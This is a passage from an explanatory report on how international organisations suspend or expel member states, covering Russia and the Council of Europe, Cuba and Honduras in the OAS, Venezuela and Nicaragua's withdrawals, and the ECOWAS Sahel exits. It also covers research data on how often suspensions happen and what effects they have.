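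Russia withheld money from the other members and got what it wanted without leaving Crimea, whereas in the EU's disputes with Poland and Hungary, the other members withheld money from the offending government. US Congress members Chabot and Connolly called the decision part of a "creeping normalization" of Russia's behaviour in *If Europe forgets Crimea, will anyone stand up to Putin*.

There were also serious arguments besides money for keeping Russia in the Council. Many Russian human rights activists, who had the most to lose, opposed expulsion because it would have taken away their right to complain to the Court. The Secretary General told the *Financial Times* that losing Russia would be "a big step back for Europe".

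In its 2022 opinion, the Assembly dated Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine from 20 February 2014. By that dating, it had restored Russia's voting rights more than five years into the war. The opinion also listed Russia's 2008 attack on Georgia, another member, which had not led to a suspension. The Council could have invoked Articles 3 and 8 at any point. The difference in 2022 was the scale of the attack, which made it embarrassing for almost any European government to defend Russia's presence.

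### What remained after removal

Some of Russia's duties continued after its expulsion. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1* (2022) sets out the consequences of Russia's suspension, and its *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3* (2022) sets out those of the expulsion.

| | Suspended, from 25 February | Expelled, from 16 March | Outside the Convention, from 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in the Committee and Assembly | Lost | Lost | Lost |
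| Russian judge at the Court | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Duty to respect the Convention | Yes | Yes | Only for acts up to that date |
| Duty to carry out judgments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for acts up to that date |
| Dues | Full | Arrears, plus a share of 2022 | Any sum still unpaid |

Russia also remained a party to Council of Europe treaties that are open to non-members, including one on corruption. It may still give and receive information at the Committee's meetings on judgments that concern it, but it cannot vote.

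The cut-off on 16 September 2022 applies to the date of the violation, not of the complaint, so people have continued to file cases. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that about 15,800 complaints unrelated to armed conflict were pending in September 2022 and that another 2,100 have arrived since. The Court has ruled on about 14,500 of these and dismissed around 2,500. In 2025, it delivered 156 judgments against Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them, according to the ECHR.

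### Unpaid judgments

Russia has refused to comply with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). Vladimir Putin signed a law allowing the government not to carry out those delivered after 15 March 2022, according to New Dosh's *The ECHR awarded compensation to the family of an activist from Kabardino-Balkaria*. The activist's family won €26,000 for each member but does not expect to receive it soon. One relative said the ruling had at least given him moral satisfaction.

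By the end of 2025, Russia owed more than €3 billion in compensation. It accounted for nearly 44% of the judgments that the Committee of Ministers was still supervising, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pending Russia cases 44% of ECtHR files*. By October 2026, the debt had passed €3.3 billion including interest. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026), it comes from more than 1,700 final judgments in favour of over 50,000 people, of whom about 30,000 are Georgian, 18,000 Russian and 2,000 Moldovan.

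None of this includes compensation for the war in Ukraine. The Court ruled against Russia on 9 July 2025 in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, but it has not yet decided what Russia must pay. Four cases between states and about 5,700 individual complaints about the conflicts in Ukraine and Georgia are still pending. The Assembly thinks the awards could reach hundreds of billions of euros.

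Collecting the money would require Russian property that other governments can reach, such as the roughly €260 billion of Russian central bank assets immobilised since 2022. On 30 September 2026 the Assembly proposed a Council of Europe fund that would recover Russian state assets and distribute them to people who had won their cases. An early draft covered only Ukraine's cases against Russia, but an amendment extended the proposal to all successful applicants. The Assembly also called for enforcement through national courts. It wants to reserve the central bank's money for future awards to Ukraine.

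The Assembly can only recommend this. The Committee of Ministers has so far done little more than record the debts, and its member governments have argued for years about whether they can lawfully spend the central bank's money. EJIL: Talk! argues that the Court's judgments offer the strongest legal basis for spending it, because Russia had accepted the Court's authority. If the governments agree, they will have a way to enforce an expelled member's old obligations, but it would depend on assets that Russia happened to leave in Europe.

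### The cost to Russian citizens

Many human rights groups accepted that Russia had broken the rules but still regretted its expulsion. The Human Rights House Foundation's *Addressing Russia’s human rights crisis following its exclusion* (2022) called the expulsion a tragedy. The war continued, and Russians lost access to the one court their government did not control. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about violations the Russian state has committed since 16 September 2022.

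The Court has also dropped cases brought by some people who complained in time. Its decision, published on 3 September 2026, covered the last 879 complaints against Russia that were unrelated to armed conflicts. More than 1,500 people and organisations had brought them, including relatives of a journalist killed in 2014 and villagers from Dagestan whose homes Russian forces had destroyed. The Court said it had limited resources and wanted to concentrate on the most significant cases, according to Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026). Amnesty International (2026) noted that the Court acknowledged some of the complaints might be well founded. The Court could restore them if Russia returned to the Convention.

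In *The ECHR Has Abandoned Russians Who Are Victims of Their Own Government*, the lawyer Grigory Vaipan and his co-author Natalia Sekretaryova (2026) called the decision unprecedented in international justice. Their objection is fair, because the Court had already dealt with about 17,000 such complaints since 2022 and these were the last. Still, a judgment would probably have brought the applicants no money for years, so they mainly lost an official finding that the state had wronged them.

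Mantilla Blanco blames the design of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 58, a state that leaves the Council of Europe also leaves the Convention, so expelling a government for violating human rights releases it from its Convention duty to respect them. The drafters could have let states remain bound by the Convention after leaving the Council. The American Convention on Human Rights has no such rule, and the Inter-American Court has held that a state's duties under that treaty do not depend on its membership of the Organization of American States.

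Supporters of expulsion reply that the organisation had to protect itself. *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe*, by the think tank ESI, argues that a state which invades a fellow member and represses its own citizens will undermine the body from within. Russia's 26 years as a member partly support this argument. Governments had admitted Russia hoping that membership would make it more democratic, but Brummer's *The Council of Europe, Russia, and the future of European cooperation* (2024) concludes that this never happened.

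Suspension had already removed Russia from the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly, while its citizens could still apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Expulsion would end that access, so it needed some further benefit to justify it. The events of 2019 suggest that the benefit was making return harder. A suspended member can bargain its way back, as Russia did that year by withholding its dues, but an expelled state has to apply again, and two-thirds of the members must agree to invite it.

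Russians probably could not have kept access to the Court either. Their government had already given notice of withdrawal when the Committee voted on 16 March, so they would have lost the Convention's protection by the end of the year at the latest. The decisive step came on 10 March, when the Committee opened the question of expulsion and gave Russia a reason to resign first. If the governments had left the suspension in place, Russia might have stayed, but it might also have ignored the Court's judgments, as it ignored the Court's order to spare civilians while it was still fully bound by the Convention.

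### Why other organisations kept Russia

Many other bodies acted against Russia in the same months, though few went as far as the Council of Europe. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development stopped new lending to Russia. The Danube Commission, which oversees shipping on the river, rejected the credentials of Russian representatives but did not suspend Russia's membership. CERN suspended Russia's observer status and, more than two years later, ended its work with most Russian institutes.

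The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) did not suspend Russia. It has 57 participating states, including the United States, Canada and all the Council of Europe's members. On the face of it, the OSCE had at least as much reason to act as the Council of Europe did, because it deals with military security and Russia had attacked another participating state.

The obvious reason the OSCE did not suspend Russia is that it decides by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. An exception dating from 1992 allows the other states to act without the consent of one that has committed gross violations, and they used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. In 2022, however, they would have needed the agreement of Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. As with the EU's Article 7, one loyal ally can block the exception's use.

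Grundsfeld, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, doubts that such rules explain much. He compared cases, including this one, in which regional organisations with overlapping membership treated the same state differently. The state's relationship with each organisation explained more of the difference than its power or the wording of suspension clauses. His evidence comes from a small set of case studies, but the argument fits the history of the OSCE, which grew out of Cold War talks between the Soviet and Western blocs and mainly serves to keep adversaries talking. The Council of Europe exists to uphold standards that its members claim to share, so a member that openly rejects them does it more damage.

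Burmester and von Borzyskowski give more weight to the rules in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*. They collected data on more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025, and found that the members' wishes and the organisation's powers together shaped when and how it acted.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Some bodies suspended Russia in 2022 without any clause that allowed it, so the lack of a rule did not stop a determined majority, but a veto can block a majority of any size. Majorities were also smaller in worldwide bodies than in European ones. When the UN's World Tourism Organization voted to suspend Russia, 40 states were in favour, 11 were against and about 40 abstained, according to press reports that Buscemi cites. At the International Labour Organization, China, Brazil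 and Indonesia were among those that objected to punishing Russia there for a war.

Russia remained in the OSCE, so other members could still talk to it there, but it also kept its veto. The OSCE had been monitoring the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. In March 2022 Russia refused to extend the monitors' mandate, and the mission had to close.

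## Cuba's suspension from the Organization of American States

The Organization of American States (OAS) excluded Cuba's government in 1962 without a written rule for doing so, unlike the Council of Europe, which had one when it removed Russia sixty years later. The OAS, founded in 1948 and based in Washington, is the main political organisation of the Americas. The exclusion lasted until 2009. Cuba's leaders stayed in power throughout and declined to return once it ended.

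The members have since written suspension rules designed for coups, and have used them once, against Honduras in 2009. The elected governments of Venezuela and Nicaragua dismantled democracy more slowly, and both gave notice of withdrawal before the other members had suspended them.

### The vote at Punta del Este

Fidel Castro's movement overthrew the dictator Fulgencio Batista in January 1959. The new government confiscated property, executed opponents and allied itself with the Soviet Union. Other American governments were slow to agree on a response. In August 1960 their foreign ministers condemned outside interference in the region, but none of their ten resolutions named Cuba. According to *The Issues at Punta del Este* (Fenwick, 1962), Peru asked in October 1961 for a meeting under the Rio Treaty, the region's 1947 defence pact, but too few governments supported it. Colombia made the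 same request a month later and narrowly won approval. The ministers met at Punta del Este, a resort in Uruguay, from 22 to 31 January 1962.

The Rio Treaty let two-thirds of the members impose sanctions, but only if something threatened an American state's territory, sovereignty or political independence. Opponents of action argued that repression inside Cuba did not qualify, and many of the region's governments had used similar methods. The case against Cuba therefore rested mainly on its Soviet alliance and its encouragement of revolution elsewhere.

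The United States first proposed that every member break off relations with Cuba and join an economic boycott. It dropped both demands and accepted exclusion as a milder alternative.

The ministers set out their decision in Resolution VI, printed in the OAS's *Acta Final de la Octava Reunión de Consulta* (1962). In its first two paragraphs, they declared that Marxism-Leninism was incompatible with the inter-American system, and that "the present Government of Cuba" was therefore incompatible with it too. In the third they excluded that government from participation, and in the fourth they told the OAS's bodies to carry this out without delay.

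Fourteen states voted for the suspension and Cuba voted against it. Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained. The required two-thirds majority of the 21 members was exactly 14 votes. Leaving Cuba out of the count would not have lowered the threshold, because two-thirds of 20 also rounds up to 14.

In *Telegram From Secretary of State Rusk to the Department of State*, Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, credited Uruguay with providing the fourteenth vote. Haiti had changed its position during the meeting and stated for the record that its only reason was the deceptions of communist propaganda.

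The six abstainers had joined the majority on the first two paragraphs, so 20 governments agreed that the Cuban government was incompatible with the inter-American system. They disagreed over what the members could do about it. Rusk minded the abstainers' legal arguments more than their votes, because those arguments implied that the majority was acting illegally. In private, all six cited severe political problems at home.

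### Excluding a government while keeping the country

Mexico objected that the members could not lawfully exclude a state without first amending the OAS Charter, and Ecuador agreed. Excluding Cuba this way would have required a special conference, ratification by two-thirds of the members and then a second conference to carry out the exclusion. Honduras, which voted with the majority, thought the existing treaties were sufficient. It conceded that some legal doubt might remain, and said it had resolved that doubt in favour of defending democracy.

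The objection was strong. As Fenwick points out, the League of Nations and the United Nations both had expulsion clauses, so the drafters of the OAS Charter had models to copy. An early draft made membership rights depend on fulfilling membership obligations in good faith, but the final text omitted this condition.

Fenwick still defended the majority, arguing that a state that denies its obligations cannot claim the rights that go with them. He thought two-thirds was a suitable majority for such a serious step. The vote would not have met the Vienna Convention's later requirement of unanimity, because six states abstained.

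The wording of Resolution VI partly avoided the problem because it excluded only Cuba's "present Government" and not the state, which continues to exist when its government changes. Cuba remained a member, but its seat was empty. Fenwick compared this to a suspension, which would let a later government take part again once the reasons for the exclusion had gone. The Danube Commission used a similar method against Russia in 2022.

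Resolution VI did not specify how the exclusion would end. The ministers also removed Cuba from the Inter-American Defense Board, which prepares plans for defending the region, and banned arms sales to Cuba, but they allowed the OAS Council to reverse either of those decisions by a two-thirds vote. The distinction between Cuba and its present government meant less as the years passed, because the government did not change.

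Resolution VI cited representative democracy among the principles at stake, but the members did not apply that standard evenly. Paraguay, Haiti and Nicaragua, all dictatorships, were among the 14 members that voted for the resolution. At the same meeting, the ministers only recommended that undemocratic governments hold free elections. They excluded Cuba for its alliance with the Soviet Union, and Cuba would have had to end that alliance to return. The Soviet Union was supplying Castro with weapons and buying Cuba's sugar, and this support was worth far more to him than a seat in the OAS.

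### What the exclusion achieved

The exclusion did not weaken Cuba's alliance with the Soviet Union. Nine months after the vote, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The alliance was already close by January 1962, so the exclusion probably did little to strengthen it either. The alliance ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the Cuban government survived.

Cuba also continued to support revolutionaries abroad. In July 1964 the OAS ministers found that it had sponsored subversion in Venezuela, where the authorities had discovered a cache of arms. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, the ministers told all members to end diplomatic relations with Cuba. That was one of the measures the United States had failed to obtain at Punta del Este. Mexico refused to comply, and in 1975 the members released one another from the obligation.

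Removal from the Defense Board had a more definite effect because it denied Cuba access to any new plans, although Cuban officers would still have known the old ones. The board had already concluded in April 1961 that Cuba's presence was harming its work, since members could hardly plan the region's defence in front of a Soviet ally.

Rusk judged the meeting mainly by how much unity it showed. He thought that small countries around the Caribbean felt directly threatened by Castro and needed the organisation's full support. By that standard, the ministers had made much progress since 1960, when they would not name Cuba. But six countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, had publicly declined to support the exclusion, and Rusk advised President Kennedy not to show annoyance with them.

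By June 2009 the United States was the only country in the Americas without full diplomatic relations with Cuba. On 3 June, at a meeting in Honduras, the OAS General Assembly agreed that Resolution VI "ceases to have effect". The second paragraph of the OAS's *Resolution on Cuba* (2009), however, lets Cuba take part again only after a dialogue that its government must request, in accordance with the organisation's "practices, purposes, and principles". The headline of Common Dreams' *OAS opens doors Cuba without conditions* (2009) is therefore only half right. Governments that wanted Cuba back and those that wanted democratic conditions could each cite a paragraph of the resolution in support.

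Cuba never requested the dialogue. That April, President Raúl Castro had said that the OAS "should disappear", and his foreign minister called the organisation anachronistic. In the 47 years since its suspension, Cuba had arranged its trade and diplomacy without the OAS. Returning would have brought few practical benefits and would have invited criticism of Cuba's one-party system.

### New rules for coups

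Once elected governments had replaced most of the region's dictatorships, OAS members began writing rules to protect those governments. They signed the *Protocol of Amendment to the Charter of the Organization of American States* in Washington in 1992, and it came into force on 25 September 1997. It added Article 9, which allows them to suspend a state "whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force". They must try diplomacy first. Suspension then requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, or 24 of 35, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

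Mexico had objected that the Charter had no suspension clause. Article 9 now provides one, but it would not have covered Cuba in 1962, because it applies only when a democratic government is overthrown, and Castro had overthrown a dictatorship.

The OAS (2001) widened the trigger in its Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the General Assembly adopted on 11 September of that year. Lagos and Rudy, in *In Defense of Democracy*, write that it turned democracy from a right within each country into a collective right under international law. Three of its articles deal with serious breaches:

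- **Article 19** covers both an "interruption" of the democratic order, such as a coup, and an unconstitutional "alteration" that seriously damages it. Either one is an obstacle to the government's participation for as long as it lasts.
- **Article 20** deals with alterations. Any member, or the OAS secretary general, can ask the Permanent Council, where every member has an ambassador, to assess the situation. The Council can try diplomacy and, if that fails, call a special session of the General Assembly.
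- **Article 21** allows that session to suspend the state by a two-thirds vote of all members if it finds an interruption and diplomacy has failed. The state must continue to meet its obligations, particularly on human rights.

Article 21 mentions only an interruption, so it is unclear whether the members can suspend a government for an alteration. The Democratic Charter is also a General Assembly resolution, and a resolution cannot amend a treaty. A government facing suspension for anything short of a coup could reasonably argue that the treaty itself covers only overthrow by force.

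### Honduras, 2009 to 2011

On 28 June 2009, less than four weeks after Honduras hosted the vote on Cuba, Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. His removal followed a dispute over presidential term limits. On 1 July the OAS General Assembly gave the new authorities 72 hours to restore him. They instead announced that Honduras was leaving the organisation. The OAS disregarded the announcement because it did not recognise them as the country's government.

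On 4 July the members suspended Honduras by 33 votes to 0, according to the Mail & Guardian's *OAS suspends Honduras over coup against Zelaya* (2009). Unlike the 1962 decision on Cuba, the General Assembly's resolution, *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (OAS, 2009), suspended "the Honduran state" rather than its government, because the Assembly still recognised the government of Zelaya, the victim of the coup. The resolution also called the coup an "alteration" of the democratic order, though Article 21 requires an interruption. Members were unlikely to contest the wording, since soldiers had put the president on a plane.

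Zelaya never returned to office. The interim government held the scheduled election in November 2009, and the winner, Porfirio Lobo, became president in January 2010. The United States and some other countries restored relations. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Nicaragua and Venezuela opposed readmitting Honduras until Zelaya could go home, according to VOA's *Honduras Readmitted to OAS* (2011). In May 2011 Colombia and Venezuela brokered a deal under which the charges against Zelaya were dropped and he returned to Honduras.

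On 1 June, four days after Zelaya's return, the OAS lifted Honduras's suspension by 32 votes to 1. Ecuador objected that Honduras still had a poor human rights record and that those behind the coup had gone unpunished. Zelaya declared the coup defeated, The Tico Times reported in *Honduras welcomed back to the diplomatic fold* (2011).

That was generous, because the people who removed him had kept him out for the rest of his term. The suspension probably helped bring him back, since the new government wanted its seat back and several members had made his return a condition. It may also have made other armies more cautious, though we can't tell from one case.

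### Why gradual change is harder to punish

In Honduras, the members could see when democracy had been interrupted and by whom. An elected president who wants to stay in power, however, can use the courts and legislature, and each step may look lawful. In 2009, judges in Nicaragua allowed President Daniel Ortega to run again despite a constitutional ban. Neither the secretary general nor any member state asked the Permanent Council to assess the ruling under Article 20.

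The Democratic Charter is also designed for cases where the government is the victim. A government that considers its democracy at risk can request help under Article 17, and the OAS needs the government's consent to send a visiting mission under Article 18. These provisions suit a president who fears a coup, but they are little use to a parliament or court that the president is trying to control, because the president's ambassador represents the country at the OAS.

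The Carter Center, an American organisation that promotes democracy, found that members had made little use of Articles 17 to 21. It recommended that they agree on what the terms mean rather than renegotiate the text. That would help a little, but many governments have a reason to keep the terms vague, because a precise definition of an unconstitutional alteration could one day apply to them.

OAS members did not, however, suspend Honduras over its 2017 election. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran for a second term after the Supreme Court set aside the constitutional ban on re-election. Irregularities in the vote were so serious that the OAS secretary general, Luis Almagro, called for a new election, but Hernández took office again.

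### How Venezuela and Nicaragua left

Venezuela's opposition won control of the National Assembly in December 2015. Judges loyal to President Nicolás Maduro then blocked the Assembly's laws and in March 2017 briefly took over its powers. The following month, the OAS Permanent Council declared this an unconstitutional alteration of the democratic order. When the Council then called a meeting of foreign ministers, Maduro's government gave notice that it was leaving the OAS.

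Under the *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1948), withdrawal takes effect two years after a member gives notice. The other members could therefore still suspend Venezuela during that time, whereas Russia's notice to the Council of Europe would have taken effect within months. In June 2018 the General Assembly passed a resolution that opened the way to suspension, with 19 states in favor, four against and 11 abstaining. Suspension itself needed 24 votes. Venezuela had sold oil on easy terms to many Caribbean states for years, which probably reduced support for the resolution.

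The OAS used the distinction between a state and its government again, this time to keep a member. Juan Guaidó, the National Assembly's leader, claimed the presidency in January 2019 and cancelled Maduro's notice of withdrawal. That April, shortly before the two-year notice period ended, the Permanent Council accepted a representative chosen by the Assembly. The OAS continued to treat Venezuela as a member, although Maduro's government considered itself out. The opposition abandoned its rival government in early 2023, and the seat has been empty since.

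Nicaragua's withdrawal was more straightforward. Ortega's government jailed the main opposition candidates before the November 2021 election. Five days after the election, 25 OAS members backed a resolution declaring it neither free nor fair. Seven abstained, and only Nicaragua voted against. A suspension would have needed 24 votes, although some of the 25 members might not have supported one. A week later Nicaragua gave notice that it would leave. It closed the OAS office in Managua in April 2022, and its membership ended in November 2023.

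Venezuela and Nicaragua gave up very little by leaving the OAS. It has no common market and no development fund on the scale of the EU's, so its members had little to withhold except a seat. Maduro and Ortega had also come to see its meetings mainly as a place where other governments criticised them.

In June 2026 the OAS called for the restoration of democracy and the release of political prisoners in Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Diario Libre's *La OEA reconoce la necesidad de restaurar la democracia* (2026) reported that the OAS described all three as part of the "inter-American community". Teletica's *OEA pide restaurar democracia en Cuba, Nicaragua y Venezuela* (2026) reported that a declaration also condemned widespread and systematic human rights abuses in Nicaragua.

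Venezuela seems the most likely of the three to return. American forces carried out a military operation in Caracas in January 2026, and a new government under an interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, has since normalised relations with the United States. In September the OAS secretary general, Albert Ramdin, urged the government to appoint an ambassador and offered help with a transition to democracy and elections. He said Venezuela did not need to apply to rejoin because it had never stopped being a member. Diario Primicia's *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación* (2026) quotes him as saying that Caracas did not appear to be planning an appointment, though he hinted at private talks.

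## What the record of a hundred suspensions shows

Cuba's 47 years outside the OAS were unusual. Almost 80% of states suspended from an international organisation later returned to it, according to figures that the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published in Good Authority. Their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), analyses every case they could find since 1914 of a state leaving or losing its place in one of 534 organisations.

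| | Withdrawals | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases up to 2022 | 387 | 101 |
| Earliest case | 1914 or later | 1939 |
| Most common background | Two-thirds aimed to negotiate a change | Almost 70% followed democratic backsliding |
| Share of states that returned | About half | Almost 80% |

### How the dataset counts a suspension

Organisations announce membership changes differently, and no common register records them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore searched news archives, then added information from organisations' records, their staff and academic publications. They count a case as a suspension if the required number of members take away some or all of one state's membership rights for breaking a rule. A ban on voting or attending meetings is enough. They also count expulsions as suspensions.

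The count covers only formal organisations with their own secretariats, so it leaves out Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council in 2022. It also leaves out sidelining, so it would not include a case like Hungary's, in which the EU froze billions of euros but took away no membership rights.

Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022. The African Union accounts for part of the rise. It suspended four countries between 2000 and 2007 and ten between 2008 and 2013. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas link the rise to growing international interest in promoting democracy after the Cold War.

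The decline is harder to explain. Soldiers were still seizing power, as the coups in West Africa after 2020 showed. One possible reason is that fewer organisations consist entirely of democracies. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) followed the membership of 73 organisations up to 2020 and found that several were no longer all-democratic because of backsliding in Europe and Latin America. But most organisations that had a democratic majority kept it, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

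### Which governments escape suspension

Most governments that weaken democracy never face suspension. In *The Punishment Phase*, a 2014 conference paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 2,395 "country-years" of backsliding between 1981 and 2007, each one a year in which one country's politics got worse. Their broad definition included coups and rigged elections, but also states of emergency and any decline in human rights scores. Fewer than 1% of these country-years involved a suspension.

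The response can differ even when the offence is similar. The African Union suspended Guinea-Bissau over a coup in 2012 but not over earlier ones. When Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, lost power in 2004, the Caribbean Community suspended the country and the OAS did not.

To look for a pattern, the authors recorded whether any organisation had suspended the state, or threatened to, in each country-year. They then ran a logistic regression adapted to rare events. This method estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. They tested these factors:

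- how far the country's score had moved that year on Polity, a scale that rates how democratic a government is
- whether an organisation had previously suspended the country for backsliding and readmitted it
- income per person and population, as measures of power
- how often the country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly
- whether the Cold War had ended

They also allowed for the country's level of democracy, whether a military officer led it and how long its leader had been in office. Because of gaps in the data, the analysis covered only 1,673 country-years.

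Worse backsliding made suspension more likely. A country whose Polity score fell by two points was 0.4 percentage points more likely to face suspension, or the threat of it, than one whose score rose by two. The authors consider this a small effect. It is larger relative to the average risk, which was under 1%, but most governments with a falling score were still unlikely to face either.

A previous suspension made a much bigger difference, raising the probability by 29 percentage points. The paper interprets this as a sign that organisations reuse a tool that has worked before. But only two countries in the sample had been suspended before, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. They appear to be Pakistan and Fiji, each suspended twice by the Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories. It is just as possible that both had repeated political crises while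 belonging to an organisation that suspends members readily.

Wealth, population and closeness to the United States had no statistically significant effect in the 2014 paper. The published article, *Credible Commitments?* (2019), covers 1980 to 2010. In its data summary, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the other members protect geopolitically important states from suspension, particularly those with a lot of oil. Their later work found that large economies and allies of regional powers also face suspension less often. The 2014 percentages don't apply to these results because the period and measures are different.

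It makes sense that a regional ally offers better protection against suspension than the United States. Several of the bodies that suspend members most often are regional, and the United States has no vote in the African Union. Regional powers also don't always want to defend democracy. Hellquist and Palestini (2020), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, list China, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan as regional powers under lasting autocratic rule, and Russia and Turkey among those with increasingly authoritarian features. When a government that depends on one of these powers rigs an election, that power has little interest in punishing it.

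Oil and economic size probably protect a state from suspension because other members may depend on its exports, as many Caribbean countries did on Venezuela's, or on its contributions to the organization's budget. A large state can also conduct its diplomacy elsewhere, so a suspension harms it less.

Suspensions are rarer in organisations with many members and in those whose voting rules give more governments a chance to block a decision. They are more common where a larger share of the members are democracies, although there are big exceptions. The EU has a high share of democracies but has never suspended a member. The Arab League consists mostly of autocracies, yet in 2011 it suspended Libya and Syria for attacking peaceful protesters. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say their surprise at those two suspensions led them to study the subject. Donno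 (2010) had already found in *Who Is Punished?* that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions.

The 2014 paper suggests another possible reason why some organisations suspend members so often. The African Union, the OAS and the Commonwealth all provide jobs that politicians can hand out to their supporters, along with generous travel allowances and diplomatic passports. Suspension therefore hurts particular people in the government as well as the country, which might make it more effective. The paper does not test this idea.

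### What suspension does to the target

The best evidence of harm concerns a country's reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that after a state leaves an organisation, by choice or not, firms that assess political risk are more likely to downgrade it. Other governments become less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

The material damage seems to be smaller, at least for states that leave voluntarily. A chapter of the book, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, tests this on economic organisations and finds limited losses on average. Governments tend to leave bodies they can do without, and they can often get similar benefits elsewhere. A suspended government has not chosen the organisation or the timing, so its losses could well be greater, but a body like the OAS has few material benefits to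 take away.

There is much less evidence that suspension changes how a country is governed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that exits sometimes lead to changes in the state concerned, but rarely to deep change on their own. The high rate of return is consistent with this, because organisations sometimes readmit a state that has only partly met their conditions. The Commonwealth suspended Pakistan after General Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999 and readmitted it in 2004, when Musharraf was still president and head of the army. It suspended the country again in 2007, after he declared a state of emergency.

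Even a real transition may have had causes other than the suspension. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria in 1995, after its military government executed human rights activists, and readmitted it in 1999, when civilians returned to power. But the military ruler, Sani Abacha, had died suddenly in June 1998, and his successor organised the elections. Nobody knows whether Abacha would have given up power to end the suspension.

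Statistics don't easily solve this problem, because a suspension often comes within days of the event that provoked it. The OAS suspended Honduras six days after the 2009 coup. An investor who sold Honduran bonds that July might have been reacting to the coup, the suspension or the prospect of cuts in foreign aid, so even daily market prices could hardly separate their effects. Mediators and foreign donors also usually press the new government in the same weeks.

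Comparing suspended countries with others is of limited help. A fair test would need pairs of similar coups where only one in each pair led to suspension, but organisations suspend the worse offenders and the countries with fewer powerful allies. Suspended countries may therefore recover more slowly because they were in deeper trouble to begin with, or faster because weak governments give in more easily to any kind of pressure.

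The record also omits most of the cases in which the threat of suspension was enough. A government that values its membership will try to back down before the vote, and an army that expects to be isolated may never attempt a coup. The suspended governments are therefore disproportionately those that didn't care about suspension or had too much at stake to stop. The 101 cases probably understate what the power to suspend can achieve, but nobody knows by how much.

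### How suspension backfired in West Africa

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had 15 members, which traded with one another on favourable terms and let each other's citizens travel without visas. It had a policy of opposing coups. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in three neighbouring members (twice in Mali, twice in Burkina Faso and once in Niger), and ECOWAS suspended all three.

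The West African bloc ECOWAS took its strongest measures against Niger. After the coup there in July 2023, the other member governments closed their borders with the country, froze its assets and threatened to use force if the army did not restore the elected president. Mali and Burkina Faso replied that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. That September the three military governments signed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States, named after the dry region south of the Sahara.

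In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. The organisation lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the following month and tried to persuade all three to stay, but they formally left on 29 January 2025. Niger's elected president had not returned to office, and ECOWAS had lost three members and most of its remaining influence over when they would hold elections.

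*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes the Sahel governments' departure from ECOWAS as an effort to save face. That is probably part of the reason, but suspension alone doesn't explain why they left, since ECOWAS also suspended Guinea after a coup in September 2021 and Guinea stayed. The closed borders and the threat of invasion gave the Sahel governments a stronger reason to leave and a foreign opponent to blame for hardship at home.

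Unlike a single suspended government, which faces its neighbours alone, these three also had each other. They share borders and were fighting the same jihadist insurgencies, so they could replace some of the security cooperation they were giving up. They kept their common currency too, because it belongs to a separate monetary union that they did not leave. The Soviet Union and its allies did something similar on a larger scale around 1950, when they left the World Health Organization and several other global bodies while setting up organisations of their own.

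On the day the three states left, ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep recognising the passports of those states' citizens and trading with them on the existing terms until further notice. This protected millions of people who live or work across those borders, but it also showed other members facing suspension that they could leave and keep much of what they valued, at least for a while.

### When departures endanger the organisation

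Members sometimes tolerate an offender because they fear the organisation will not survive without it. The most famous precedent is the League of Nations, which had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. In most other cases the fear appears exaggerated. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and later extended the data to 2020. They counted an organisation as dead once it had fewer than three members, had held no full meeting for ten years or had closed its secretariat.

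On average, a withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to cease to exist, and even several withdrawals had no strong connection with its end. The state that leaves is often the one that disagreed most with the others, and a smaller group with similar aims can find it easier to take decisions, even though it has to share the costs among fewer governments. After Britain voted to leave the EU, public support for European integration rose in other member countries.

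Founding members are the exception, because their departure does increase the risk. The authors attribute this to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. Organisations that lose an economically powerful state tend to last longer, which surprised the authors. Sometimes the departure forces a reform, and sometimes the powerful state comes back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, twice and returned twice, and its third departure is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

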